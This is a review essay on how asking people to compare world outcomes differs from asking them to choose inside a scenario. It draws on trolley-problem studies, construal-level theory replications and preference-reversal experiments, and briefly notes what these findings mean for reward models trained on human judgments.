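# Outside-View and Embedded Framings in Eliciting Human Judgments About World Outcomes

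## Judging a world and choosing within one

Psychologists, economists and philosophers often want to know which outcomes people think are better, and by how much. A researcher can describe the outcomes and ask respondents to compare them, or can put respondents in a situation and ask them to choose what to do.

The trolley problem, a thought experiment from the philosophers Philippa Foot and Judith Jarvis Thomson, can be posed in either form. A runaway trolley will kill five workers unless someone flips a switch to divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one. A researcher can ask, "Which world is better, the one where five die or the one where one dies?" Or the researcher can place the respondent next to the switch and ask, "Would you kill the one?" Someone could answer "the one where one dies" to the first question and "no" to the second without feeling they had changed their mind.

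The comparison of worlds is an outside-view framing, in which the respondent compares or rates world-states as an observer with no part in them. A world-state is a complete description of how things are or turn out, including who exists and how well their lives go. (Forecasters instead use "outside view" to mean reasoning from similar past cases.) The question at the switch is an embedded framing, which places the respondent inside a situation, with a role, options and sometimes something to lose.

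Philosophers build ethical theories partly on intuitions about cases, so a theory's verdicts could depend on how a case was worded. In public policy, surveys help determine who gets health care. *An inquiry into the different perspectives that can be used* (Dolan, Olsen and colleagues, 2002) distinguishes six perspectives that such a survey could ask people to adopt, and the right one depends on normative considerations and the policy at hand. AI developers use human evaluations, which *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) surveys, to train reward models that score outputs by predicting which ones people prefer. If the question affects people's evaluations, it can also affect the scores.

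### What is better, what is allowed, what one would do

"Which world is better?" calls for an axiological judgment, which compares states of affairs as better or worse. "May you throw the switch?" calls for a deontic judgment, which is about whether an act is required, permitted or wrong. Tappolet, in *The normativity of evaluative concepts*, traces the two words to Greek terms for what has worth and what binds, and divides the concepts into two families, one containing good, bad and indifferent and the other containing obligatory, permissible and forbidden. Deontic concepts can be defined in terms of each other, so that an obligatory act is one that it is forbidden not to do. The links between the two families are looser. G. E. Moore held that a person must do an act if and only if it has the best consequences. Tappolet accepts that this may be true but denies that it is a truism, and a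 person can understand both "better" and "must" and still reject it. A respondent can therefore prefer the world with one death and leave the switch alone without contradiction.

In *Population ethical intuitions*, Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (2022) build their surveys on this distinction by asking which populations are better, regardless of what respondents would be willing to bring about. They note that people may think one world-state better than another and still think it wrong to choose the option that leads there. For the same reason, they distinguish their work from a pilot study by the psychologists Paul Rozin and Edward Royzman, which concerned what respondents would do. That study had people imagine pressing a button that would give one person a minute of intense pain and someone else ten minutes of similarly intense pleasure.

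Survey wording can easily blur the line between judging a world and choosing within one. "Should" can express either an evaluation or a directive. Tappolet cites Ralph Wedgwood's example "there should be world peace", which describes what is desirable without giving anyone in particular anything to do. "Would you" is worse because it elicits a prediction, as Kahane and Shackel (2010) point out in *Methodological Issues in the Neuroscience of Moral Judgement*. A squeamish person may think it right to push a man off a bridge to save five others and still expect not to do it. Kahane and Shackel also object to the common wording "Is it appropriate to...?", because a yes does not show whether the respondent thinks the act is required or merely permitted, or whether the alternative is also permissible. They recommend using plainly normative words and considering asking about both options.

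The review *Beyond Trolleyology* uses "moral judgments" for answers to "is it acceptable to do X?" and "moral decisions" for answers to "would you do X?". *Discrepancies between Judgment and Choice of Action in Moral Dilemmas* compares these two questions. Neither question involves comparing worlds, so any difference between the answers is between a deontic judgment and a prediction of one's own conduct.

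### Five things that change together

Besides the kind of judgment, five features of the respondent's position usually change between the first trolley question and the second: role, stake, whether the consequences are real, psychological distance and response task. An experimenter who changes all five and finds a difference will not know which of them caused it.

A reader's role in a scenario can be to observe or to act. The philosophers Thomas Nadelhoffer and Adam Feltz varied this role while changing almost nothing else. Feltz, Harris and Perez reprint the wording in *Actor-Observer Differences in Intentional Action Intuitions*. One group read that "you" are standing next to the switch, while the other read the same story with "John" in place of "you" and the verbs adjusted to fit. Both groups judged whether flipping the switch was morally permissible. The comparison isolates role well,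 but it is narrower than the opening pair because readers of the John version still judge an act rather than a world.

Gold, Pulford and Colman (2014), in *The outlandish, the realistic, and the real*, varied role in another sense. Their respondents always judged somebody else, a man named Peter, who was either walking near the tracks or riding the runaway train. In a second setting, Peter was either an audience member or a contestant at a game show, and could press a button to divert a rolling ball from five players' tokens toward another player's token. Respondents read that pressing the button would not affect Peter's own winnings. Otherwise, they might have thought that Peter had money to lose when he was a contestant.

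A stake is what a person stands to gain or lose from the outcome, and this report is concerned with the respondent's stake. Placing the respondent among the five workers, with a remote control for the switch, changes their stake but not their role. Leaving John at the switch and placing the respondent on the track gives an observer a stake. Health economists face the same distinction when they ask people about payment. Tsuchiya and Watson (2017), in *Re-Thinking ‘The Different Perspectives That can be Used When Eliciting Preferences’*, separate the user of a treatment, the person who pays for it and the assessor of its value. Someone who says what they would pay to cure an illness they will never get is a payer and an assessor but not a user. Someone who estimates what patients would pay for their own cure is only an assessor.

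Changing only the respondent's personal stake in a dilemma is harder in practice than in theory. Nonami, Ohtomo and colleagues (2026), in *Third- and concerned-party positions in moral dilemmas*, compared dilemmas in which only strangers could die with dilemmas in which the respondent was one of the five people in danger. They kept the numbers at one against five, made everyone else a stranger, and held every story to between 185 and 194 Japanese characters. But the setting changed along with the stake. The stories without a personal stake happen on a railway, and the stories with one happen in a burning department store and in a clan's cemetery.

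*Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence* describes a version of the trolley problem that uses mice, since the dilemma can't be run on people with real consequences. Experimenters connected an electroshock machine to two cages, one with five mice and one with a single mouse. They told participants that the five would receive a non-lethal shock in 20 seconds unless they pressed a button to divert it to the one. Other participants read the same dilemma as text. Participants had nothing to lose in either version, so the comparison separates the effect of a choice being real from the effect of having a personal stake in it. In *What we say and what we do*, participants chose between personal gain and sparing another person harm, in a real and a hypothetical version. There the two effects are combined, because the participants' own money was at stake only when the choice was real.

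Psychological distance is how far something seems from oneself, the present, one's location, or certainty. In the trolley case, an experimenter can move the accident from tomorrow to next year, or from the respondent's town to another continent, without changing anything else. *Personal relevance affects the perceived immorality of politically-charged threats* describes such an experiment, in which the psychologists Nira Liberman and Yaacov Trope had people imagine doing everyday activities either "tomorrow" or "next year". According to their construal-level theory, people think about distant things more abstractly.

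Distance cannot always be varied separately from the other features. Replacing "you" with "John" changes social distance as well as role, because John is another person and so further from the self. Likewise, an imaginary accident is further from certainty than a real one. It is easy to change the date without changing the role, but it may be impossible to change the role without also changing some kind of distance.

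The response task is the form of answer a question calls for, such as a rating, a matching value, a ranking or a choice. An observer of the trolley case could pick the better world, rate each world from 0 to 100, or say how many deaths on the side track would make the two worlds equally bad. The observer's role and the facts are the same in all three tasks. The opening pair of questions differs in response task, since the first is a choice between two worlds and the second is a yes-or-no question about one act. *Being blind (or not) to scenarios used in sacrificial dilemmas* avoids this problem by putting "How appropriate is it for you to...?" and "Would you...?" on the same six-point scale.

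### Whether the two questions describe the same facts

Kahneman and Tversky (1984), in *Choices, Values, and Frames*, made framing a central topic in the study of decisions. They argued that people can prefer different options when the same decision problem is described differently. This violates the invariance criterion of rational choice, which says that the description should make no difference. The criterion applies only if the descriptions refer to the same options. If the facts differ, we would expect even a perfectly consistent person to give different answers.

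The opening pair fails this test because the first question mentions deaths and the second a killing. *The Rejection of Consequentializing* (Muñoz 2020) distinguishes an act's narrow outcome, the sum of its downstream effects (here one death or five), from its broad outcome, which includes the act itself. In Muñoz's footbridge example, the only way to stop the trolley is for a large man to land in front of it. Muñoz describes the common-sense view that it would be for the best if the wind happened to blow him off the bridge, but wrong to shove him, though the deaths are the same in both cases. A respondent told only the narrow outcome, "one dies," can imagine that the wind caused the death rather than a person.

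An experimenter can make the comparison fairer by describing the act in both worlds: "Which is better, a world where a bystander leaves the switch alone and five die, or a world where the bystander throws it, killing one, and the five live?" Whether the two framings would still produce different answers is an open question. The philosopher Kieran Setiya, quoted in *Iterating Badness in the Paradox of Deontology* (2017), argues that in general, when you should not harm one person to benefit others, you should not want other people to do it either. On that view, an observer who thinks the killing is wrong should also hope that the bystander leaves the switch alone, and much of the apparent disagreement between the framings would come from leaving the killing out of the original question about worlds. Philosophers who think that the reason against killing is agent-relative, meaning that it refers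 to the person who has it, can expect the difference to remain.

Respondents also add facts of their own. A person who imagines standing at the switch may think of the police, the victim's family, or the chance that the switch will jam, whereas the stated outcome "one dies" rules out a jam. Gold and colleagues partly address this by stating what follows from each option and adding that Peter is aware of all these facts.

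### Three ways for answers to differ

If the facts match and the answers still differ, the difference may be a shift in the average answer, a change in the order of the options, or a low correlation between the same people's answers to the two questions. The invented ratings below distinguish these. Three people rate throwing the switch from 0 to 100, first as observers and then as the person at the switch. All three rate leaving it alone at 50 both times.

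| | Observer | At the switch: average shifts | At the switch: order reverses | At the switch: no correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 90 | 80 | 40 | 75 |
| Ben | 80 | 70 | 30 | 90 |
| Carla | 70 | 60 | 20 | 75 |
| Average | 80 | 70 | 30 | 80 |
| Throwing it beats leaving it (50)? | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Correlation with observer ratings | | 1 | 1 | 0 |

When only the average shifts, all three people rate throwing the switch a little lower but still prefer it. When the order reverses, all three prefer to leave the switch alone, but Ann still rates throwing it highest and Carla lowest, so the correlation stays perfect. In the last column, the average and everyone's preferred option are unchanged, but Ann's rating as an observer doesn't predict how she compares with Ben at the switch. Someone who uses a survey only to rank outcomes will be misled by the reversal, but predicting which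 people will act requires the correlation that is lost in the last column.

A shift need not mean that people value anything differently. Kaiser and Wilson (2019), in *The Campbell Paradigm as a Behavior-Predictive Reinterpretation of the Classical Tripartite Model*, develop an idea of the psychologist Donald Campbell's: words and deeds can express one underlying attitude, and deeds usually cost more. They use the Rasch model, in which the log-odds that a person does something equal the strength of the person's attitude minus the cost of the behaviour:

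$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \theta - \delta$$

If two people have attitudes θ of 1 and 0 and the cost δ is 0, their chances of saying yes are 73 and 50 per cent. If the cost rises to 2, their chances fall to 27 and 12 per cent. The first person will now probably say no, even though their attitude hasn't changed and they are still more likely than the second to say yes. *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence* makes a similar point that a single decision process could produce different answers to real and hypothetical dilemmas if its threshold for acting were stricter in one than in the other. So when someone's answer changes, a yes or no alone doesn't show whether they now rank the outcomes differently or whether the cost of one of the acts has risen.

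An experiment's design also limits which of these differences it can detect. In the first experiment by Gold and colleagues, each person read one of six scenarios, so groups can be compared, but there is no second answer from the same person to correlate with the first. *Being blind (or not) to scenarios used in sacrificial dilemmas* asked each participant both of its questions, one straight after the other. The two answers can therefore be correlated, but people may adjust their second answer to agree with their first.

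## Whether psychological distance changes moral judgment

Psychological distance has the most developed theory behind it of the five features that usually change between an outside-view question and an embedded one. Construal-level theory, which Liberman and Trope began by comparing "tomorrow" with "next year", explains in three steps how distance could change a moral judgment.

First, distance makes people think more abstractly. *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction* (Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a friend's wedding. A year ahead, a guest pictures well-dressed people celebrating a couple's love, but the day before, the guest thinks about what to wear and how to get there from the hotel.

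Abstract thinking makes moral principles more prominent because they are more general than the circumstances of a particular act. In their experiments, the psychologists Tal Eyal, Liberman and Trope used a story about a brother and sister who sleep together once, use contraception and decide never to do it again. Someone thinking abstractly notices mainly that the act is incest, while someone thinking concretely also takes the precautions into account.

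Judging by principle makes both praise and blame more extreme, because it leaves out circumstances that would have softened them. If a fashion company gives to the poor and its sales rise as a result, a distant observer is likely to see generosity, while someone closer is likely to give more weight to the sales.

People comparing world-states are usually far from them in every way the theory covers. The worlds are hypothetical, the people in them are strangers, and nothing in them happens here or now. The theory therefore predicts that people rating such worlds will apply principles more, judge more strongly, and make less allowance for circumstances than people making choices here and now.

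### Judging near and distant acts

The results Eyal, Liberman and Trope published in 2008 fitted the theory. Žeželj and Jokić (2014), in *Replication of Experiments Evaluating Impact of Psychological Distance on Moral Judgment*, describe three of their experiments, all with small Israeli samples. In one, 58 people read about the siblings, a family that eats its dead dog, and a woman who cuts up an old national flag for cleaning rags. They judged the acts more harshly when they imagined them happening next year rather than the next day. In another, 40 people judged six acts more harshly from the viewpoint of someone they knew than from their own. In the third, 47 people rated good deeds as more virtuous when the deeds were a year away.

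There was also some evidence that distance brings principles to mind. *The effects of psychological distance on spontaneous justice inferences* recounts an experiment in which people who thought of the flag story as distant tended to describe the act as desecrating a national symbol rather than as cutting a flag into rags.

In 2012, the psychologists Han Gong and Douglas Medin tried to extend this work by changing how abstractly people thought without changing the distance. They asked 34 American students either why they should improve and maintain their health or how they could do it, then asked "why?" or "how?" about each answer. Asking why should lead people to think about goals, which are abstract, and asking how should lead them to think about means. The students then judged the flag, the siblings, the dog and a student who cheats in an exam. The theory predicts harsher judgments after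 "why", but Gong and Medin found them after "how", averaging 3.7 against 2.5 on a scale where 5 meant extremely unacceptable. They found the same pattern in three more experiments, including one about good deeds, which students praised more after "how". When they repeated Eyal and colleagues' experiment on time with 36 Americans, they also got the opposite result, with harsher judgments of acts happening tomorrow.

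Žeželj and Jokić repeated four of these experiments with psychology students in Belgrade to try to resolve the conflict. Both original teams gave them materials and data. Žeželj and Jokić chose samples large enough to give a 95 per cent chance of detecting effects as large as the original ones.

The table gives their results in standard deviations, which measure how much individual answers vary. If two groups differ by 0.2 standard deviations, a random member of the higher group will outscore a random member of the lower group about 56 per cent of the time. At 0.9, the figure is 74 per cent. A positive number means the result went in the direction construal-level theory predicts.

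| What differed between groups | Belgrade students | Effect in Belgrade | Effect with earlier data added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongs happen tomorrow or next year | 116 | −0.06 | −0.07 |
| Own viewpoint or an acquaintance's | 105 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Good deeds happen tomorrow or next year | 84 | −0.26 | 0.06 |
| "How" or "why" questions beforehand | 48 | −0.68 | −0.34 |

Neither result for time in Belgrade differed reliably from zero. Three laboratories had now run the same experiment on wrongs and got different results. Judgments were harsher at a distance in Israel, harsher nearby in the United States, and no different in Serbia. The samples in Israel and the United States were small enough that chance could have played a large part. The students in Belgrade also rated the flag story as slightly acceptable, so they may have had no principle against it for distance to make more prominent.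 But they condemned the siblings and the family with the dog about as strongly as participants elsewhere did, and they didn't rate those stories more harshly when they were set next year.

The change of viewpoint did replicate, and it comes closer than the others to the difference between embedded and outside-view framings. But it doesn't isolate that difference, because the students were still judging an act rather than a world outcome, and an acquaintance's viewpoint isn't neutral. A student who thinks of a strict aunt, for example, may give the harsher rating they expect she would give.

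Other research suggests that the effect of social distance depends on who acted. Gong and Medin, in *Commentary on Žeželj and Jokić (2014)*, cite experiments by the psychologist Joris Lammers in which temporal distance made people harsher about others' conduct and more lenient about their own. *Moral parochialism and contextual contingency across seven societies* reviews research in which people usually judged members of their own group more extremely than outsiders, both positively and negatively. If outsiders are more socially distant than insiders, the theory predicts that people will judge outsiders more extremely.

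### The original authors' reply

Eyal, Liberman and Trope responded to the replications in 2014 with a new explanation of the "how" and "why" results. They suggested that asking why someone did wrong may lead people to look for excuses. People asked why the siblings slept together, for example, would be more likely to think "because they loved each other" than "because they were immoral". The "why" questions, which usually make people think abstractly, would then have drawn their attention to the circumstances.

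Eyal and colleagues tested the idea on 83 students, asking some to consider why the person in each story had acted, others to consider how, and the rest to do neither. The "why" group reported thinking more about the circumstances and less about the violated value than the "how" group did. They also judged the acts less harshly, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.079). The result for the violated value is less certain than it appears, because the paper reports the same test statistic for it as for harshness but a different p-value, 0.043, so at least one of the figures must be a misprint. In a rejoinder, Žeželj and Jokić gave the same instructions to 107 students reading stories about good deeds. The "why" group gave slightly less praise, again just short of significance, but didn't report thinking reliably more about circumstances or less about values.

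The new explanation is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to test. If thinking about "why" can lead to principles in one story and excuses in another, researchers need to know which to expect before they run the experiment. Žeželj and Jokić offered other possible explanations, such as that thinking about how people do things makes a wrong more vivid, or that the circumstances sound like poor excuses when people attend to them.

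Eyal and colleagues offered only what they called initial thoughts about the missing effect of time. They suggested that the stories might violate values about purity and authority, which social distance might bring to mind more than temporal distance does. Gong and Medin pointed out that none of the studies of time under discussion had checked whether imagining next year made people think abstractly.

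### Distant dilemmas and distant intentions

Sacrificial dilemmas, in which someone can harm one person to save several, are a harder case for the theory because both sides can appeal to an abstract principle, either "do not kill" or "save the most lives". *Up Close & Personal* (2022) describes an experiment in which people read dilemmas rewritten to seem near or distant. Participants found killing one person to save many less acceptable when the dilemma seemed near.

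If distance made the rule against killing more prominent, the result should have been the reverse. The result does fit the version of the theory in *Moral Hypocrisy on the Basis of Construal Level*, which says that people focus on the outcome of a distant event and the process of a near one. An observer would then count the lives saved, while someone at the switch would think about the killing. *Up Close & Personal* treats its result as partial support for the theory, which seems about right. The theory can treat either the rule or the number of lives as the more abstract consideration, so it can explain both results afterwards, but it predicted neither.

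Distance can also change which facts matter to people without changing how harsh they are on average. In an experiment in *Construal level and free will beliefs shape perceptions*, people judged how responsible a man named Alex was for what he did. In some versions of the story, Alex had the broader goal in mind when he acted (a "distal" intent). The near and far groups were about equally harsh overall, but this intent raised his responsibility rating by 1.8 points in the far group and by only 0.8 in the near group.

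*Observers' motivated sensitivity to stigmatized actors' intent* describes similar results for a fatal blow struck 75 years ago rather than two weeks ago, and, among Canadian participants, for an event in Russia rather than Canada. People who thought of the event as distant gave more weight to the actor's goal and less to whether the physical movement was deliberate. Comparing only average ratings would not have revealed this difference.

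### Whether distance makes people think abstractly

All these moral predictions depend on the claim that distance makes people think abstractly. Calderon and colleagues tested that claim on 11,775 people at 78 laboratories in 27 countries and regions. Their study was a registered report, so reviewers assessed the methods before the researchers collected any data.

The researchers measured abstraction with the Behavior Identification Form, a questionnaire that asks people to choose between two descriptions of an everyday activity. Locking a door, for example, can be described as "putting a key in the lock" or "securing the house". The more often someone chooses descriptions like the second, the more abstractly they are assumed to be thinking.

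Two of the four experiments repeated well-known studies. Liberman and Trope (1998) compared 32 people imagining either tomorrow or next year and found a difference in abstraction of 0.92 standard deviations. When Calderon and colleagues repeated the comparison, the difference was 0.08. People imagining next year chose an average of 9.41 abstract descriptions out of 19, against 9.09 for people imagining tomorrow. In a 2006 study, 68 students in New York imagined moving to an apartment 3 or 3,000 miles away, and the difference was 0.55. In the replication it was 0.04, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

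The remaining two experiments were new designs. In the one on likelihood, people imagined helping a friend who would move only if they got a job. The friend had either a 95 per cent or a 5 per cent chance of getting it. The effect was 0.03, also indistinguishable from zero.

The experiment on social distance found the opposite of what the theory predicts, with an effect of −0.27. Participants imagined another person doing the activities, and they chose more abstract descriptions when that person resembled them. The researchers tailored the imagined person to each participant. For example, a 24-year-old British woman might imagine Hannah, who is 26 and has a similar education and interests, or Paul, who is 44 and shares neither.

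The questionnaire caused the backwards result. Its abstract descriptions tend to be more flattering than its concrete ones, so that greeting someone is described abstractly as "showing friendliness" and concretely as "saying hello." A participant who just wanted to be nice about Hannah would have seemed to be thinking abstractly about her. A reviewer had raised this possibility before the experiment began, so Calderon and colleagues asked 302 other people to compare the descriptions. These people rated the abstract ones as more positive by 0.75 standard deviations. Adjusting for those ratings reduced the effect of social distance to 0.006. The experiment therefore gives no evidence that people think more concretely about strangers, or that they think more abstractly about them, as predicted.

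These results are harder to dismiss because the questionnaire and the manipulations had passed their checks. In earlier tests, telling people to think abstractly or concretely changed their questionnaire scores by 1.42 standard deviations. People also rated next year as much further away than tomorrow, and the other three manipulations passed the same kind of check. Experiments in the earlier literature were generally too small to detect small effects reliably. The median experiment had 70 participants, whereas detecting an effect of 0.08 with 80 per cent reliability takes nearly 5,000.

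Sánchez, Coleman and Ledgerwood got a more favourable result in *Does temporal distance influence abstraction?*. They had 485 Californian students enter the date one day or one year ahead, spend a minute imagining their lives then, and fill in the same questionnaire. They had preregistered the study, committing to an analysis in advance. Students imagining next year chose 13.9 abstract descriptions out of 25 on average, against 12.6 for those imagining tomorrow, a difference of 0.28 standard deviations. This is good evidence that time has some effect, though the difference is well below the 0.49 that a 2015 literature review estimated. Sánchez and colleagues also list an unpublished 2009 study in which 897 people showed a small effect in the opposite direction.

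The problem extends beyond this questionnaire. *Empirical Audit of Construal Level Theory* (2025), presented at a meeting of the Society for the Improvement of Psychological Science, reports replications of 20 randomly chosen published studies of the theory. Each replication used 2.5 times the original sample, for a total of 6,513 participants, and 19 of the 20 studies failed to replicate. The average correlation was below 0.10, roughly equivalent to a difference of 0.2 standard deviations.

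Replication Index's statistical analysis, *Construal Level Theory is Bullshit* (2022), had already given reason to expect this. It examines 3,970 test results from 200 articles and estimates that only 14 per cent of the tests researchers ran, including unpublished ones, would have reached significance. At that rate, up to 31 per cent of the published significant results could be false positives, or up to 67 per cent given the uncertainty in the estimate.

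### What the theory's defenders say

Defenders of the theory replied to Calderon and colleagues in 2026. The main reply, *The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal*, argues that the project fell below the usual standards of psychological research. According to the reply, many participants were inattentive or weren't native speakers of the language they were reading, and some translations lost the intended meaning. The manipulations were confusing, weak or mixed up with how positive the descriptions were, and the manipulation checks didn't test what participants had actually experienced. The reply also reanalyzes some of the data and reports a new replication, both of which show an effect of time on abstraction.

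Some of these criticisms are fair. Calderon and colleagues had each participant rate a distance used in an experiment they hadn't taken part in, although the aim was to keep earlier answers from influencing the rating. About 17 per cent of participants couldn't correctly say what they had been asked to imagine.

But leaving those people out hardly changes the effect of time, which stays at 0.08, though it is no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. Adjusting for how positive the descriptions are raises it only to 0.12. Calderon and colleagues also found no evidence that the results depended on country, language, or whether people took part online. These checks can't rule out that the manipulation was too weak everywhere. That possibility deserves to be taken seriously because the effect was larger in California, where students spent a minute imagining the day in question. Even so,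 the defenders' new evidence concerns time, and the large replications still show no effect of space, likelihood or social distance.

A second commentary, *Rethinking the Evaluation of Psychological Theories*, also questions the measurements, but it focuses more on how psychologists should revise a theory as evidence builds up than on whether this theory has passed or failed.

### What is left of the explanation

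If moral judgments depended only on how abstractly people were thinking, moving an act from tomorrow to next year would change the judgment by as much as it changes abstraction, which Calderon and colleagues estimate at 0.08 standard deviations and Sánchez and colleagues at 0.28. Moral judgments also depend on other things, so the real effect should be smaller. This calculation assumes that the questionnaire captures the relevant kind of abstraction, and Calderon and colleagues acknowledge that it covers only part of what the theory means by the word. The claim that abstract thinking makes judgments harsher is also doubtful, because three laboratories found harsher judgments after "how" questions than after "why" questions, though the Israeli result was marginal.

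The leading explanation of why people might judge distant worlds and present choices differently has lost most of its support. A researcher who finds such a difference can't attribute it to abstract thinking without measuring how abstractly people were thinking and showing that this accounts for it.

These results don't rule out an effect of framing. The experiments on distance mostly asked people to rate a single act and varied its date, its location or the viewpoint. They didn't ask people to rank whole worlds and then choose within one, or give them a stake in the outcome. Changing the viewpoint had a sizeable effect in both Israel and Belgrade. Since social distance had no detectable effect on abstraction in the much larger study, the viewpoint effect probably has a cause other than abstraction, such as people's guesses about how strict their acquaintances are.

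## How rating, matching and choosing produce different rankings

Changing the response task can reverse how people rank two options, even if their role, stake and distance from the outcome stay the same. Psychologists call this preference reversal, and its best-known demonstration uses bets.

### Choosing a bet and pricing it

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, paired bets that were worth about the same on average. One pair was:

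- a safe bet, with a 99 per cent chance of winning 4 dollars and a 1 per cent chance of losing 1 dollar
- a risky bet, with a 33 per cent chance of winning 16 dollars and a 67 per cent chance of losing 2 dollars

In the first experiment, 173 male students said which bet in each pair they would rather play. About an hour later, they imagined owning a ticket for each bet and named the lowest price at which they would sell it. A student who would rather play the safe bet should also ask more for it than for the other bet. The table shows the results for six pairs.

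| | Asked more for the safe bet | Asked more for the risky bet |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the safe bet | 8.5% | 42.5% |
| Chose the risky bet | 3.1% | 45.9% |

Students chose the safe bet about half the time, and in 83 per cent of those cases they then asked a higher price for the risky one. Of the 173 students, 127 (73 per cent) did so every time they chose a safe bet. Students rarely chose the risky bet and then asked more for the safe one.

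Lichtenstein and Slovic argue that people setting a price for a bet start from the amount they could win, because both are in money. They then adjust downward for the odds and the possible loss, usually by too little. A 99 per cent chance of winning 4 dollars needs almost no adjustment, but a 33 per cent chance of winning 16 dollars needs a lot. People choosing between bets have no such starting point, since they can compare odds with odds and prizes with prizes.

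A second experiment, with 49 pairs of bets, supports this. The ratio between the two prizes helped predict which bet people priced higher but was unrelated to which one they chose, while differences in the possible losses predicted choices but not prices. This time students named the most they would pay for a bet rather than the least they would accept. When they had chosen the safe bet, they priced the other one higher only about half the time. Asking for buying prices instead of selling prices may therefore affect the ranking, although the bets were different too.

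Real money didn't remove the effect. Fourteen students played their bets on a roulette wheel and could win up to $8, under rules that made stating their true price the best strategy. Eleven of them still reversed their preferences at least some of the time. Lichtenstein and Slovic found the same pattern among casino patrons in Las Vegas (*Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*).

Students in these experiments saw two bets at once when choosing but only one at a time when pricing, so more than the response task varied. One student said his valuation of the risky bet had changed because "it wasn't being compared with something". *How does preference reversal appear and disappear?* describes experiments that varied the task independently of whether people saw the gambles separately or together. People who saw them separately preferred the riskier ones, whether they were choosing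 or pricing, but preferences differed when the gambles were shown together. Some of the apparent difference between choosing and pricing may therefore come from whether people are comparing the gambles.

### Trading lives against money

In *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice*, Tversky, Sattath and Slovic (1988) found a reversal in a question about public policy. They told people that traffic accidents killed about 600 people a year in Israel and described two programmes for reducing the number. Some people chose between the programmes. Others did a matching task, where they saw the programmes with one of the four figures missing and filled in the value that would make the two equally attractive.

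| | Deaths a year | Yearly cost, millions of dollars | Chose it | Preferred it, judging by matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programme X | 500 | 55 | 67% | 4% |
| Programme Y | 570 | 12 | 33% | 96% |

Suppose the cost of programme X is missing, and someone fills in 30 million dollars. This implies that they would spend at most 18 million more on X than on programme Y to save another 70 lives. X actually costs 43 million more, so they should prefer Y. Someone who fills in 80 million should prefer X.

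The break-even point is $43 million divided by 70 lives, or about $614,000 per life. In the choice task, two-thirds of people acted as though a life was worth more than that, compared with 4 per cent in the matching task.

Tversky and colleagues propose that people give more weight to the attribute they consider most important, here lives, when choosing than when matching. A person choosing can reason that X saves more people and stop there, and that reason is easy to defend. A person matching has to work out a rate of exchange between lives and money, so they give more attention to cost. On this account, the weights depend on the task, so people have no single rate of exchange that both tasks reveal.

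Everyone in this experiment answered an outside-view question about the same two outcomes, yet their ranking reversed when the task changed. If a researcher asks observers to choose between two outcomes but asks people inside the situation to put a price on them, the rankings could therefore differ because of the task rather than the framing. Reward models are commonly trained on pairwise choices, and participants in this experiment gave lives more weight when choosing.

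Neither task is obviously the correct one. "Always save more lives" can't be most people's complete view, since few would spend the whole national budget to prevent one more death. But people aren't used to naming an exact exchange rate, and a number they invent in a survey may be a poor guide to what they care about.

### Seeing one option or both

Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues (1999), in *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options*, distinguish joint evaluation, in which people see the options side by side, from separate evaluation, in which they see them one at a time. In one study they review, people imagined settling a dispute with a neighbour. One settlement gave them 600 dollars and the neighbour 800, and the other gave each side 500. When people saw both settlements, 75 per cent found the unequal one more acceptable. When they rated the settlements one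 at a time, 71 per cent rated the equal one higher.

*The Evaluability Hypothesis* (Hsee, 1996) explains this by how easily people can judge each attribute on its own. People can easily tell that a split is unequal, but they struggle to say whether 600 dollars is a good settlement without something to compare it with. Seeing both options makes the difference in money obvious, so people give money more weight. The same explanation covers a study of voting. When people compared two candidates, they preferred one who would create 5,000 jobs but had a misdemeanour conviction to one who would create 1,000 jobs and had a clean record. When the candidates were rated separately, the one with the clean record was rated higher.

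Hsee tested the explanation by giving some people the missing information. Students said what they would pay for two CD changers, one holding 5 discs with 0.003 per cent sound distortion and the other holding 20 discs with 0.01 per cent. All of them knew that less distortion was better, but only half learned the range of distortion on the market.

| | 5 discs, better sound | 20 discs, worse sound |
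|---|---|---|
| Range unknown, seen together | 228 dollars | 204 dollars |
| Range unknown, seen separately | 212 dollars | 256 dollars |
| Range known, seen together | 222 dollars | 186 dollars |
| Range known, seen separately | 222 dollars | 177 dollars |

The reversal disappeared when Hsee told people what the distortion figures meant. This is good evidence for the hypothesis, because he kept the response task the same throughout.

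When people evaluate options separately, they can even value less over more. In an experiment by Hsee (1998), people who saw only one set of dishes judged a set of 24 intact dishes more favourably than a set containing the same 24, seven more intact ones and a few broken ones. The preference reversed among people who saw both sets.

If the hypothesis also applies to judgments of whole worlds, people should be less sensitive to numbers when they rate worlds one at a time than when they compare two. Most people don't know whether 570 road deaths a year is high for a country of a given size, but they can recognise a killing as bad without comparing it with anything.

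Joint evaluation is not necessarily more accurate than separate evaluation. Sunstein (2018), in *On Preferring A to B, While Also Preferring B to A*, points out that the experiments don't establish whether either is reliable. For example, a difference in distortion between two CD changers may seem important when a shopper compares them in the shop, but someone who takes one home may never notice it.

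### Judging two dilemmas together

*If You're Going to Do Wrong, at Least Do It Right* (Barak-Corren, Tsay and colleagues, 2017) applied the comparison to trolley problems. In the "divert" dilemma, flipping a switch sends a boxcar onto a side track, killing one worker and saving three. In the "drop" dilemma, flipping a switch opens a trapdoor under a large man, whose body stops the boxcar and saves five. The moral difference is that the man's death is the means of saving the others, while the worker's death is a side effect. Both dilemmas use a switch, so the difference doesn't come from having to push anyone.

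Some participants read only one dilemma, while others considered two at once, imagining themselves between two sets of tracks with time to flip at most one switch. The first experiment asked 300 people what they would do. The second asked one sample what they would do and another what they should do.

| | First experiment, "would" | Second experiment, "would" | Second experiment, "should" |
|---|---|---|---|
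| Divert seen alone: flip the switch | 75.5% | 87.5% | 73% |
| Drop seen alone: flip the switch | 41% | 41.4% | 38.4% |
| Both seen: drop | 45% | 42.5% | 45.6% |
| Both seen: divert | 18.1% | 23% | 18.8% |
| Both seen: neither | 37.2% | 34.5% | 35.6% |

People were much more willing to divert than to drop when they saw only one dilemma, but dropping became the most popular option when they saw both. The pattern was nearly the same whether the question asked what they "would" do or what they "should" do, so the change isn't limited to people's predictions of what they could bring themselves to do.

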